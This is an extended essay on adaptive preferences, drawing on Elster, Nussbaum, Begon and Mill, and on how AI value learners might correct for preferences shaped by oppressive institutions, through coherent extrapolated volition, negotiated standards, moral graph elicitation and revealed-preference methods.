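Nobody can discount every preference that has a cause, so philosophers have proposed tests for identifying the suspect ones. Procedural tests depend on how a preference arose, not on what it is for. Elster's test is whether the preference changed unconsciously. Marilyn Friedman's is whether the person endorses the preference on reflection. John Christman's is whether she would have resisted the process that produced it if she had been paying attention. Narayan's is the easiest to pass, since she accepts any choice by a normal adult who has no serious cognitive or emotional impairment and isn't under outright coercion. Friedman, Christman and Narayan offer their tests as accounts of autonomy, or what makes a preference a person's own, but a value learner could also use them to decide which preferences to discount.

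Substantive tests look at what the preference is for. Nussbaum argues that Elster's approach lacks a theory of what people need. Her example is a set of videos that an Indian organization for self-employed women made to show women more of their options. If the videos had taught the women to hide in the house all day, nobody would have called that an improvement, however much it had changed their awareness. Nussbaum therefore starts from a list of central capabilities, the opportunities that a flourishing life requires, such as nourishment, bodily health and practical reason. A habitual preference to go without one of these doesn't count in deciding what belongs on the list, but an equally habitual preference to have it does.

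Khader also judges preferences by whether they are compatible with flourishing, but she worries more about how outsiders should respond. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of her 2011 book, she wants public institutions to intervene through deliberation, respecting people's agency and serving their own deeply held desires to flourish.

Begon combines the two approaches. A monk and a woman in a patriarchal society may both prefer to own very little, so a test of content alone must treat them the same. But the monk knew other ways of living and was free to choose them. Begon would discount a preference to do without some central opportunity only if the person had never had it. Nussbaum, by contrast, requires people to value that opportunity.

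### Two hard cases

Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife buys the clothes her husband prefers, entertains the guests he wants to see, and moves to a new city for his job without giving much weight to her own friendships. She rarely forms interests of her own, and she considers the ones she does form less important than his. She seems entirely happy.

The encyclopedia's entry on disability includes Connie Panzarino's account of her life. At 42, she was mostly paralyzed, could eat only puréed food, and needed assistants to reposition her every 20 minutes. She also ran a therapy practice, owned her home, had a lover, traveled, wrote, and made art with her mouth. She said she had chosen to live as fully as she could.

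| Test | The Deferential Wife | Connie Panzarino |
|---|---|---|
| Elster: did the preference form unconsciously? | Discount, if she slid into deferring without noticing | Count, since she describes a choice |
| Friedman: does she endorse it on reflection? | Count, if she does | Count |
| Nussbaum: does it reject a central capability? | Discount | Depends on how the list describes each capability |
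| Begon: did she lack the opportunity in question? | Discount, if she never had real alternatives | Possibly discount, but only as evidence of what people are owed |

Procedural tests have trouble with a deferential wife because her upbringing may have shaped the judgment she would use to reflect. Paul Benson objected to Christman that if the norms go deep enough, a woman wouldn't have resisted them even if she had noticed herself adopting them. Friedman answers that autonomy comes in degrees, so a woman who endorses her own subservience can be autonomous, but less so than one who rejects it. Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, suggests looking at autonomy over time and into the future. Some deference could then be compatible with autonomy, and it would matter whether the wife could still change her mind later.

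A substantive test, which judges a preference by its content, would easily discount the wife's preference, but it would also discount the preferences of other women. Friedman describes a woman who stays with an abusive husband because she believes in her religion's norms of marriage. Friedman counts her preference as autonomous if those norms are what she cares about most, but a substantive test would dismiss it however carefully she had thought about it.

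Some philosophers go further and say that nobody can be autonomous under oppressive conditions. In *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (2020), Khader argues that such theories have perverse consequences. People usually appeal to autonomy to stop others from making decisions for them, and oppressed people could not do so if oppression destroyed autonomy by definition.

Panzarino's case is difficult for the opposite reason, because outsiders may dismiss a true report. Most disabled people say they have a high quality of life, much higher than other people estimate. In a 2023 review of the research, Avram Hiller found that disabled people rate their quality of life somewhat lower on average than non-disabled people do, and much lower for certain disabilities. He doubted that discrimination could explain the whole difference, but found strong evidence that most disabled people have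 good lives.

Skeptics attribute disabled people's high ratings of their own lives to adaptation. People who become disabled learn new skills, change their goals, compare themselves with different people and get used to things that were unpleasant at first. Some of this happens unconsciously, so the ratings might fail Elster's test. But people also adjust in these ways when they marry, have a child or move to another country, and hardly anyone doubts parents who say they are content because they have adapted to having children. The encyclopedia entry argues that philosophers should apply the same test to all such changes.

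Elizabeth Barnes objects that a substantive test assumes what it is supposed to prove. If the question is whether a disability makes life worse, rejecting a disabled person's testimony requires evidence independent of the claim that disability makes life worse. Nussbaum's method also risks being circular, because people with reliable preferences are supposed to agree on the list of capabilities, but their preferences count as reliable only if they value what is on the list.

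The history of Nussbaum's list supports Barnes. Early versions included the use of all five senses, which implied that no blind or deaf person could flourish. In about 2000, Nussbaum broadened this requirement to being able to use the senses because she recognized how well many disabled people live. She could make that correction only because she hadn't used the earlier list to dismiss the people who contradicted it.

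Begon's test isn't circular, since it doesn't require anyone to value the opportunity they are judging. She argues that deaf people already have the capability to use their senses, and that most of what disables them is how societies treat them. But she thinks severe paralysis and chronic pain unavoidably remove some central capabilities. Someone born with such a condition would therefore fail her test, no matter how well they understood their own life.

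### A person's interests and what they are owed

Begon makes this less harsh by distinguishing two ways a preference can be unreliable. It can be a poor guide to the person's own interests, or a poor guide to what justice entitles people to. The widow who feeds her children first may be serving her own interests as well as anyone could in her position, but her acceptance of poor health is no reason to give widowers priority for doctors. The fox's preference is a poor guide only to his interests, since he would be better off with the grapes but nobody owes him any. A kidnapping victim's attachment to the kidnapper is a poor guide to both.

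Begon (2020) argues in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice* that only the first kind of mistake involves irrationality, so a government can set aside a preference when deciding what people are owed without calling anyone irrational. Even if Panzarino was entirely right that her life was good, that would not justify cutting the number of her assistants.

What people are owed also changes over time. Begon thinks that sixteenth-century people who had the health and food that could reasonably be expected then would pass her test, while twentieth-century widows with equally poor health and modest expectations would fail it. The widows' contemporaries regarded much better health as part of a decent life, and the widows had been denied it.

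Much of the disagreement over the hard cases seems smaller once it is clear what decision the preference is meant to inform. If a Pirzadi woman asks for help planning her week, the helper should follow her preferences about going out. If a ministry wants to know how many school places to provide for girls in her community, the same preferences are a bad guide, because they formed where girls had little access to school. This distinction doesn't settle the case of the Deferential Wife, where the dispute is about whether deferring is good for her.

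### Adaptation in AI alignment

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, brought this debate to AI researchers. He compares several things an AI system could align with, including a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences and well-being. He finds three faults with revealed preferences: people sometimes want things that harm them, they sometimes want to harm or control others, and they adapt their preferences to their circumstances. On the third, he quotes Sen's remark that people who have had hard lives and few opportunities may be more easily reconciled to deprivation, and adds that they may mistakenly believe they are entitled to nothing better. An AI system that responded only to their preferences could act on data that is "heavily compromised and reflects entrenched discrimination".

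In Begon's terms, this is mainly a worry about entitlements. It applies most strongly to systems that allocate things such as medical appointments or loans among many people, and less strongly to an assistant carrying out one person's wishes.

Gabriel considers replacing a person's actual preferences with those she would have if she were rational and informed, but notes that this requires a corrective filter, so the system would no longer learn only from what it observes. He is more sympathetic to aligning AI with well-being, understood to include health, education, shelter, relationships and self-worth. He thinks people disagree relatively little about these. That is probably true of these broad categories, but the dispute over the five senses was about how to describe a capability that nearly everyone agreed was valuable, and a careless description would have dismissed the lives of blind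 and deaf people. Gabriel doesn't think well-being is enough. He argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, which raises the question of whether people who have adapted to deprivation get a say in choosing them. Begon would exclude some of their preferences when deciding which capabilities are central.

In a system that serves many people, multiplying an adaptive preference by a number less than one, which is the obvious way for an engineer to discount it, can hurt the person the discount is meant to help. Suppose a clinic divides ten hours of a doctor's time in proportion to the need people report. A widow reports a need of 1 and a widower reports 4, so she gets two hours and he gets eight. If the clinic decides that her report is adaptive and halves its weight, her share drops to about an hour and seven minutes.

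She needed the clinic to disbelieve her claim to be well, but it gave her less of a say instead. The clinic could fix this by replacing her report with better evidence, such as a medical examination. If a doctor examined her and rated her need at 5, she would get about five and a half hours. This works for malnutrition because a doctor can measure it. No such examination exists for the Deferential Wife, so an engineer who overrode her stated preference would have to replace it with some view of a good life.

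## What people would want under freer institutions

An engineer who doesn't want to impose a view of the good life could try to work out what a person would have wanted if she had lived under freer institutions. The distortion would be the gap between that and what she wants now. The philosopher John Stuart Mill thought nobody in Victorian England could measure this gap for women.

### Mill on the nature of women

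In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), Mill answered people who said that women were naturally suited to living under men's authority and accepted it.

In The Subjection of Women, John Stuart Mill disputed that women accepted men's rule over them. Many thousands had petitioned Parliament for the vote, and he thought nobody could know how many others silently agreed with them. Women's silence was weak evidence of consent, because a wife who took her husband to court for violence then had to go back and live under his power.

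Mill argued that women's acceptance of their position wasn't good evidence of what they would want under freer institutions. A slave owner could rely on fear, but men wanted wives who obeyed willingly, so they used girls' whole education to produce such wives. An adult woman's character therefore came from both nature and training, and nobody knew what it would be like with different training because nobody had observed a society in which men didn't control women.

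To show that a difference between the sexes was natural, someone would have to subtract everything that education or circumstances could explain and see whether anything was left. That required knowing in detail how circumstances form character, which nobody did. Women's own testimony would have helped, but few women had published any, and the success of those few depended on men. Mill concluded that no one was yet "entitled to any positive opinion on the subject".

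Suppose men score 4 points higher than women on some measure of interest in politics. We can't tell from the scores alone how much of that gap comes from upbringing. If upbringing accounts for all 4 points, the sexes are naturally alike. If it accounts for only 1, men are naturally more interested by 3 points. If it accounts for 6, women are naturally more interested by 2 points, and upbringing has more than reversed the difference.

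The argument therefore supports only the conclusion that we don't know what women would want if they were free. The claim that they would want the same things as men and the claim that they would want to stay at home both need a comparison we don't have. Mill mostly respected this limit. For example, he called it only probable that few women who could do anything else would choose marriage on the legal terms of the time. But he also wrote that no other class of dependents had had its character so thoroughly distorted from its natural proportions. His argument doesn't support that claim, because he could see how hard men had worked to shape women but couldn't measure the result without knowing what the natural proportions were.

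Mill thought the law could change before anyone knew what women's nature was. He argued that if women can't do a job, nobody needs to forbid them to do it, and if they do it less well than men, competition will keep them out. Parliament could open every occupation and let women find out what they could do by trying. Their first choices wouldn't settle what their nature was, though, because they would have grown up under the old rules. Mill said much the same of the women writers of his day, whose opinions he thought came largely from their upbringing.

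### Is there an institution-free baseline?

Mill wanted a comparison with a society in which men didn't control women. That society would still have schools, marriage laws and markets, which would also shape what women wanted.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people form their preferences by interacting with institutions, tools and each other. Even asking a question can affect the answer. For example, people favor a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive it than when they hear how many die, even though the odds are the same. Kanwal and Tran conclude that systems that structure how people interact are "never neutral".

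The baseline for what people really want in matters like voting or marriage has to be some other set of institutions, because people with no institutions at all wouldn't form such preferences. A child who grew up without a family, a language or any rules would have no view on either.

Talk of distortion still has meaning. Saying that a school made a girl want to be a secretary is a claim about how she would have turned out at a different school, and it can be true or false. Calling the other school's pupils undistorted is a further judgment. People often approve of deliberate shaping, and Kanwal and Tran give moral education and public health work on smoking as examples.

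### Fully informed preferences

One way to avoid choosing between societies is to imagine the same person with better information. The philosopher Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what she would want herself to want if she considered her situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. The informed self advises the actual self, so she might want to spend her own days on a hard problem in mathematics but not necessarily want the actual self to do so.

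Some informed preferences are easy to estimate. Suppose a woman doesn't apply for a hospital job because she wrongly believes the hospital won't hire married women. A researcher can tell her the truth and see whether she applies. With enough women in her position, the researcher could inform a random half of them and compare the two groups' application rates. Tan and colleagues regard informed preferences as a partial solution for cases like this, where people are learning about the world or about what they already want.

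It is much harder to inform someone about what another life would be like. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the whole approach is unworkable. One difficulty is that some lives depend on not knowing others. A woman in an enclosed religious community may find her life meaningful partly because she has never seriously imagined a different one. An adviser who had also lived as a lawyer and a jazz singer couldn't experience it the same way. If the adviser forgot each life before starting the next, she could experience them all properly, but her comparison of them afterward might depend on which of the three women's personalities she had at that point.

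Connie Rosati raises a different problem, which Norlin (1995) summarizes in a review of her work. A person's good, she argues, has to connect with what that person cares about. An adviser who vividly knows a thousand lives might care about very different things from the woman she is advising, who could reasonably ask why she should listen to the adviser.

It also isn't obvious why information should carry so much weight. If some things are good for a person whatever she thinks of them, better information helps her detect them. But according to the forum post *Against Utilitarianism*, most people who appeal to idealized preferences think that her informed reaction is what makes something good for her. They therefore need some other reason to prefer her informed reaction to her actual one.

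When an institution has changed someone's preferences, more information may not undo the change. The girl who wants to be a secretary might already know the pay and hours of every career, and if a researcher told her that her school had steered her, she might not mind. Tan and colleagues point out that when someone's preferences adapt to an oppressive environment, neither the old nor the new ones need be better informed. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a set of preferences doesn't determine what counts as "full information", so the analyst has to decide by appealing to some outside idea of a good or authentic life.

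### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a more ambitious baseline, under which a future superintelligent AI would aim to do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together".

In Yudkowsky's simplest example, a man called Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Fred wants box B in the relevant sense. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill a man he hates, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If Fred would be horrified by his decision once his hatred had faded, Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of what Fred wants.

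Yudkowsky describes three ways an extrapolation can become less reliable. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. Spread is how unpredictable the result is, and muddle is how much her wishes contradict each other. The AI would act where many people's extrapolated wishes agree, but it wouldn't simply follow the majority. A weak, muddled preference held by 60 percent of people could lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 percent.

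The aim is to escape the limits of present institutions rather than record them. Many people once thought slavery was normal and harmless, and Yudkowsky wanted the AI to discover which of today's practices people would later regard with the horror they now feel about slavery.

Estimating this would require a detailed model of every living person's mind and of how billions of people would influence each other as they changed. Yudkowsky meant the task for a superintelligence, and he warned people against making similar estimates about their friends. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, Yudkowsky thinks the friend's answer should settle the matter. By this rule, a well-meaning man in 1869 couldn't claim to speak for a woman who had heard the case for women's suffrage and still rejected it.

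Even with a perfect model, what people would want may depend on the society in which the simulated people grow up together. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a forum post, contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know how a simulated grid of cells will end up. More knowledge wouldn't obviously lead them to the same interests. In Bowles's model of conformity, a trait could die out or take over depending on how many people had it at the start, and the same could happen in a simulated society.

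Yudkowsky proposes that people's extrapolated wishes would themselves determine which influences to include, perhaps leaving out trashy television. But people who grew up under different influences might each choose the ones that produced them. He accepts that there could be several self-consistent end points, and that the programmers' starting definition could greatly affect which one humanity reaches. This doesn't trouble him much as long as the result is a good place to live. To choose the starting point fairly, he suggests following the advice you would give your worst enemies if they were building the AI and honestly wanted to get it right. This rule discourages programmers from favoring their own side, but it doesn't guarantee a single answer.

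The order in which an AI combines and extrapolates people's wishes also matters. *CEV*, another forum post, argues that wishes become harder to reconcile the further one extrapolates them, so it is better to combine them before extrapolating. This could be a bad idea for people living under oppression. Suppose 60 percent of a country accepts a caste system that nearly everyone would reject after reflection. If the AI combined everyone's current wishes first, it would count support for the caste system before anyone had reconsidered it.

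### People who have lived under several systems

Researchers can avoid simulating anyone by asking people who have lived under more than one system. Mill complained that only one had been tried. East Germans, for example, had lived under both Communism and a market economy when researchers asked them about the welfare state in 1997.

But they had all lived under the two systems in the same order. Doctors who compare two drugs on the same patients usually start half of them on one drug and half on the other, so that they can separate the effect of the drug from that of the order. A fair comparison of two societies would need people who had moved in each direction.

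Even people who have lived under both of two systems may not give a single answer about which is better. Suppose some people grew up under system A and moved to system B, others did the reverse, and everyone prefers the system they grew up under by 1 point. If the two groups are the same size, the average preference is zero. If twice as many people moved from A to B as from B to A, the average favors A by a third of a point, but only because of who moved. Migrants are also an unusual sample, as were the people who left East Germany for the West.

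Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes a woman who is thinking of getting married and knows that she will prefer to be single if she marries and to be married if she stays single. She can't use her preferences to determine which life is better, because they depend on which one she is living. Similarly, people might always prefer whichever of two governments they don't live under.

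The method works best when people who moved into an institution agree with people who moved out of it. Free Black Americans whom kidnappers sold into slavery wanted to get out, as did people born into it. Most freed people also turned down gang labor once they could. An analyst doesn't need a complete theory of the right baseline to conclude that slavery had hidden what these people wanted. The choice of baseline matters more for questions such as how much a state should provide, where people seem to keep some attachment to what they grew up with.

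### Negotiated standards

Some researchers respond to these problems by no longer treating preferences as the target. Tan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role and negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, for example, and a general assistant should do what a good assistant does. The assistant wouldn't assume it knows what its user values, and it would let her values change without manipulating them.

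On this view, preferences are still useful as evidence. Tan and colleagues point out that raters who train language models usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they personally want it. Their judgments help the model learn a standard. If most raters miss a certain kind of discrimination, the developer can give more weight to the judgments of the people it affects instead of treating the majority's verdict as the goal.

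But people negotiate under institutions too. Suppose a factory owner and his workers are negotiating the rules for an AI system that assigns shifts, and good rules would be worth 10 to them in total. If the talks fail, the owner can go on assigning shifts himself, which is worth 4 to him, and the workers get nothing. If they split the remaining 6 equally, the owner gets 7 and the workers get 3. If both sides had the same fallback, they would get 5 each. The agreement reproduces the inequality the parties started with, and workers who have learned to expect little might be content with it.

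Tan and colleagues require more than consent, and they consider two accounts of a fair agreement. In the first, everyone must gain relative to a fair starting position for bargaining. In the second, which they find more promising, the standards must rest on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. An AI system could also follow rules that people would agree to under suitable conditions, even if they haven't done so. They say better algorithms won't be enough, because societies must also build economic and political orders in which people can agree freely.

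On this reply, the outcome does depend on institutions, and reforming them becomes part of the project. Somebody still has to set a baseline by saying what a fair starting position or a reasonable objection would be. That baseline is easier to argue about because the workers can see that the owner's fallback is 4 and theirs is 0, whereas nobody can see what they would have wanted after a different childhood.

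### Richer models of value

Edelman, Tan and colleagues want AI systems to record why people want things. If a woman puts her career ahead of her relationships, her preference ranking looks the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to pressure. They propose "thick models of value", which set conditions on what can count as a value. For example, a value might have to be part of living well for the person, not just a means to something else. A new value might also have to improve on an old one, perhaps by correcting an error or covering something the old one left out.

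Klingefjord and colleagues developed a method called moral graph elicitation, in which a language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants first wanted ChatGPT to tell her not to have one, because of the Bible. When asked what they would pay attention to in making such a choice, they mentioned, for example, whether she could talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one of these values to another would become wiser, and the researchers combined the judgments into a graph to find the values that people considered wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 percent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value wasn't judged the wisest.

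Edelman and colleagues also want to change institutions, which they think distort people's values in passing them on. For example, a person's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement score for a recommendation system, then a count of daily users for the company, then quarterly revenue for investors. One of their proposals is an AI intermediary that would negotiate for large groups of consumers and pay companies according to how much they improved customers' lives, by the customers' own standards.

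A critic could say the interview is an institution too. Researchers wrote its questions, a company trained the model that asks them, and the people judging what is wise grew up in one country. If American institutions had left nearly everyone with the same blind spot, 89 percent of Americans might still call the result fair.

Edelman and colleagues reply that no method avoids such choices. A researcher could ask about infinitely many comparisons, so even someone who only measures preferences needs some idea of what values are in order to pick the questions. Edelman and colleagues would rather state the assumptions openly. They also compare their models to a grammar, which limits the form of a sentence without dictating what anyone says, and they want the people who hold a value to judge whether a change improves it. They acknowledge that the work is still mostly theoretical, and they don't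 yet know whether the interviews would work with larger and more diverse populations.

The approach would probably help separate values from passing fashions and addictions, but it is less clear that it could identify values that come from an unjust upbringing. The Deferential Wife might sincerely say that she pays attention to what her husband needs, and that this is part of living well for her. Her answer has the right form, so the interview would help only if she came to see some other value as wiser. Friedman's test of reflection has the same weakness.

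### A fixed floor

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, doubt that a better procedure can solve the problem. They argue that negotiators who hold harmful values may simply endorse those values. Kazeev and Phan want developers to train AI systems to a fixed minimum standard of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, whatever the local population prefers.

Of the four parts, competence, which means solving the user's problem, is the goal, and the other three limit how the system may pursue it. An assistant could write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial. It also couldn't exaggerate a treatment's benefits to get a patient to take it, even if the treatment would make the patient healthier. If it can't help within these limits, it refuses. Within them, it should adapt to people's different views on matters such as economic growth versus conservation.

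Kazeev and Phan argue that values and institutions keep each other in place. Where officials are corrupt, people have reason to rely on bribes and personal connections, which helps corruption survive. The pair cite the World Values Survey, in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable. About nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Lebanon, Egypt and Jordan also said that getting a job through connections is common, though this measures what they think happens rather than what they want. An AI system that learned from local preferences could help people use bribes and connections more efficiently.

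Kazeev and Phan address the objection that their floor is itself a product of Western institutions. They grant that any defense of it comes from within some tradition, but they argue that each part can be judged by something other than popular opinion: accuracy by the facts, competence by results, honesty by what the system itself represents as true, and lawfulness by whether officials apply rules predictably and to everyone. They respond to the complaint that this is undemocratic by arguing that majorities have often endorsed unjust rules, and that the preferences of whichever raters a company happened to hire aren't democratic either.

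This is a good reply for accuracy and honesty, since a regime can't make a false statement true by persuading people to believe it. It is weaker for lawfulness. In Mill's time the law closed many occupations to women, and officials could have enforced it predictably against every woman. Kazeev and Phan don't claim that every law is just, and their system wouldn't have to carry out every lawful request. They say that if a law requires an AI system to state a falsehood, no answer can meet the standard, and the developer must obey or leave the market. They say much less about laws that forbid people to leave a bad situation, such as those that made it a crime to help someone escape slavery.

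The floor also leaves most adaptive preferences unchanged. Kazeev and Phan say that gender roles have no external benchmark, and that the user's own goal determines what counts as a competent answer. If a woman asks for help becoming a more obedient wife, an assistant could help her very effectively while being accurate, honest and lawful.

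## Correcting a value learner for the conditions behind its data

Minimum standards of honesty and accuracy limit what an AI system may do, but the system still has to learn what people want, often from records that an institution has shaped. Developers who know how the institution affected those records can partly correct for the effect.

### Setting aside suspect choices

The simplest correction is to ignore the choices the institution affected. Economists have a similar problem with people whose choices depend on trivial details, such as the order of items on a menu. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed a cautious rule that ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Where her choices conflict, the rule gives no ranking.

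Suppose a factory's social club offers a worker a rally, a picnic and a concert, and she makes these choices:

| Options | Conditions | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| Rally or picnic | Foreman watching | Rally |
| Rally or picnic | In private | Picnic |
| Rally or concert | In private | Concert |
| Picnic or concert | In private, picnic listed first | Picnic |
| Picnic or concert | In private, concert listed first | Concert |
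| All three | In private | Concert |

If the analyst keeps every choice, the analyst can infer only that the worker prefers the concert to the rally. Dropping the choice she made in front of the foreman lets the analyst also infer that she prefers the picnic to the rally. The analyst still can't rank the picnic and the concert, because the order of the list seems to have determined her choice between them.

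The rule never ranks options in a circle. If the concert beat the picnic, the picnic beat the rally and the rally beat the concert, she couldn't choose anything when all three were available, because each would be ruled out by another. This guarantee requires at least one usable choice from every set of options, so it can fail if an analyst drops too many choices.

Bernheim and Rangel would drop a choice if the person had failed to take in or use relevant information. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left, see no cars and step in front of traffic coming from the right. Coercion is different, because the worker understood her situation. She really did prefer the rally to a picnic followed by a punishment. Dropping that choice keeps the analyst from misreading it, but also discards evidence of how much she feared the punishment.

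If the foreman was always watching, no choices would be left to learn from. For people in a comparable position, such as those with severe dementia, Bernheim and Rangel suggest using the choices of similar people whose decisions aren't suspect. Economists similarly used free workers' choices in place of enslaved people's, which works only if the two groups have similar preferences.

AI researchers have tried screening out inconsistent raters. When Ghafouri and colleagues did this, they found that verdicts reversed, which shows how much it matters whose answers a developer drops. But this screening wouldn't catch a frightened rater who gives the same safe answer every time.

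### People who choose against the pressure

Most datasets record each person only once, so an analyst can't see whether anyone's choices conflict. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) shows how to infer some preferences from such data. Suppose 40 percent of an internet company's customers let it use their data when they have to opt in, and 65 percent do when they have to opt out. Customers who opt in have gone against the default, so they presumably want to share. The same reasoning suggests that the 35 percent who opt out don't want to. The other 25 percent go along with whatever the default is. Of the 75 percent who would choose the same way under either policy, 53 percent (40/75) want to share.

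This calculation assumes that the company assigned customers to the two policies effectively at random, and that the default doesn't change what anyone wants. It also assumes that making an option the default never leads anyone to reject it, and that people who would choose the same option under both policies want that option.

The last assumption fails if another pressure is present under both policies. In the two factories described earlier, workers attended 88 percent of rallies under the heavier penalty and 62 percent under the lighter one. An analyst who treated the heavier penalty like a default would compare the 62 percent who attended under the lighter penalty with the 12 percent who stayed away under the heavier one. The formula would imply that 84 percent of workers with steady preferences like rallies, yet only 27 percent of all workers would go if there were no penalty. The 12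 percent who defied the heavier penalty almost certainly wanted to stay home, but the 62 percent were still under threat, so their attendance is much weaker evidence that they wanted to go.

Goldin and Reck also use changes in how strongly the default affects people. Suppose a random group of customers gets a simpler form, and now 45 percent of them opt in under one policy and 50 percent opt out under the other. The form has made another 20 percent of customers choose independently of the default, with 5 percent opting in and 15 percent opting out. Only a quarter of these customers want to share their data, compared with 53 percent of those the default never swayed. Relaxing enforcement for a random group of workers could similarly reveal what those who then changed their behavior had wanted, but it would reveal nothing about workers who were still too frightened to change.

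### Estimating preferences and penalties together

If everyone in the data was under some threat, the analyst has to estimate the threat along with people's preferences. In the rally example, the log-odds of attending equal the worker's preference for attending plus the product of the punishment's severity and the chance of receiving it. Attendance sheets and punishment records can supply most of what the analyst needs.

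Suppose each factory sent out 1,000 invitations. The first had 119 absences and punished 12 of them, or about 10 percent. The second had 378 absences and punished 19, or about 5 percent. If the punishment and the workers' preferences are the same at both, then

preference + 0.10 · severity = 2

preference + 0.05 · severity = 0.5.

The solution is a severity of 30 and a preference of −1, so the workers would rather stay home. The analyst had to know in the earlier version of this example that one factory's expected penalty was half the other's, but here can get that ratio from the punishment records.

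Twelve punishments is a small number, though, and the first factory could easily have punished 8 absentees or 16 by chance. The estimated preference would be about −3.9 with 8 and about −0.4 with 16. The analyst can be fairly confident that the workers dislike rallies, but not about how much. A proper joint estimate would therefore include every combination of preference, severity and risk that makes both sets of records reasonably likely, instead of treating the 10 percent as exact.

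More records would reduce this error but leave other problems. Workers respond to the risk they believe they face, so the analyst would ideally also have interviews or letters showing what they expected. The factory might punish known troublemakers more often, in which case the average risk is wrong for nearly everyone. It might also leave its worst punishments out of its records. And the identifiability theorems require people in different environments to have the same preferences, which punishment records can't establish.

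Economists have done the easier version of this, where the penalty is already known. For example, they built Denmark's car tax into a model of what car buyers want. AI researchers have developed some of the methods needed for the harder version, where the penalty must be estimated too. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) cites several that learn a person's mistakes along with their reward function, but these model the person's own limitations, not penalties imposed by someone else. Adding a penalty to the equations would be fairly easy, but finding reliable records of enforcement would not. Estimating a secretive institution's threats jointly with people's values is still a proposal.

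### Asking again in safety

If the analyst can reach the people in the records, it may be better to ask them again where the institution can't punish them. List experiments offer some protection to people who still live under the institution. Exiles and people interviewed after a government falls may be able to speak more freely.

Exiles are rarely typical of the people who stayed. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 people in a country oppose the government. If 10 percent of opponents leave but only 2 percent of everyone else does, the exiles will be 30 opponents and 14 others. An analyst who interviewed them would estimate opposition at 68 percent instead of 30. The analyst could correct this by reweighting, as with censored text, but would have to know how likely opponents and others were to leave. Matching exiles to people at home by age and education would help only if exiles and people at home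 of the same age and education had similar opinions.

Exiles may still worry about relatives who stayed behind. Some are applying for asylum and have reason to emphasize persecution. Those who left long ago have spent years under other institutions, which may have changed their views.

Interviews after a government falls can include people who never left the country, but hindsight can distort their answers. Some may falsely claim to have opposed the government, as Kuran warned, and others may honestly misremember. Researchers can check some answers against old records. For example, if a fifth of the people listed in a party's membership files denied ever joining, researchers would have reason to doubt other convenient memories. They can also ask what people want now, though that is a different question from what they wanted then.

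People may need time to find out what they want under the new conditions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a similar problem, in which an observer infers the preferences of someone who is still learning them, such as a viewer trying different kinds of movies. An observer who assumes only that the viewer's average loss from poor choices eventually shrinks to zero can work out which choices are best, but not how much better they are. Under the stronger assumptions that the viewer follows the logistic choice rule and that their estimates of what they like become accurate, the observer can also recover the relative values. Similarly, people's behavior in the first few months of free elections or newly legal newspapers may be a poor guide to how strongly they care about either.

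Exiles and people interviewed after a government falls are both likely to overstate opposition to it, so their agreement that everyone hated the government is weaker evidence than it seems. Answers that go against this tendency are more convincing. For example, East Germans who had protested against their government had no obvious reason to exaggerate their support for state welfare.

People's answers vary even when nobody is under threat. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The researchers repeated six of the cases within and between sessions, and analyzed answers from 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, people changed their answer to the same case 6 to 20 percent of the time, and more often when the case involved difficult trade-offs. Some had apparently begun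 to consider fewer features, while others seemed to vary at random. The researchers conclude that choices alone don't show how or why someone's moral preferences changed.

An analyst should interview some people twice under protection, to measure how often answers change even when the conditions stay the same. If 30 percent of answers change between a public interview and a protected one, but 12 percent change between two protected interviews, the effect of protection is probably closer to 18 percentage points than to 30.

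Once researchers have better answers, they may not need to train a new AI system from scratch. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) describes a system that first learns a small set of dimensions along which people's preferences differ, then represents each person by the weight they give each one. New participants answer a few of the original questions, and the system estimates only their weights. It then uses these people's reward models as a jury that votes on the AI's possible responses. Freedman tested this on simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, not on real people whose circumstances had changed.

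In principle, a developer could use the same method to add exiles, or people interviewed in safety, to the jury. But the original dimensions stay fixed. If everyone in the original data was too frightened to criticize the government, the system may not have learned a dimension that separates critics from supporters, and new weights couldn't make up for the missing dimension.

### Ranges instead of single answers

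When several preferences fit the evidence, the analyst can report the whole range. Goldin and Reck do this with data from an American company that changed its pension plan in 1998. When employees had to opt in, 49.1 percent joined, and when they had to opt out, 85.9 percent did. How many wanted to join depends on what the analyst is willing to assume:

| Assumption added to the basic ones | Employees who prefer to join |
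|---|---|
| None | 35.0% to 100% |
| The default pushes everyone the same way | 49.1% to 85.9% |
| Also, people who resist the default are at least as likely to want to join | 49.1% to 77.7% |
| Instead, people of similar age, sex, race and pay have similar preferences whether or not they follow the default | 75.0% |

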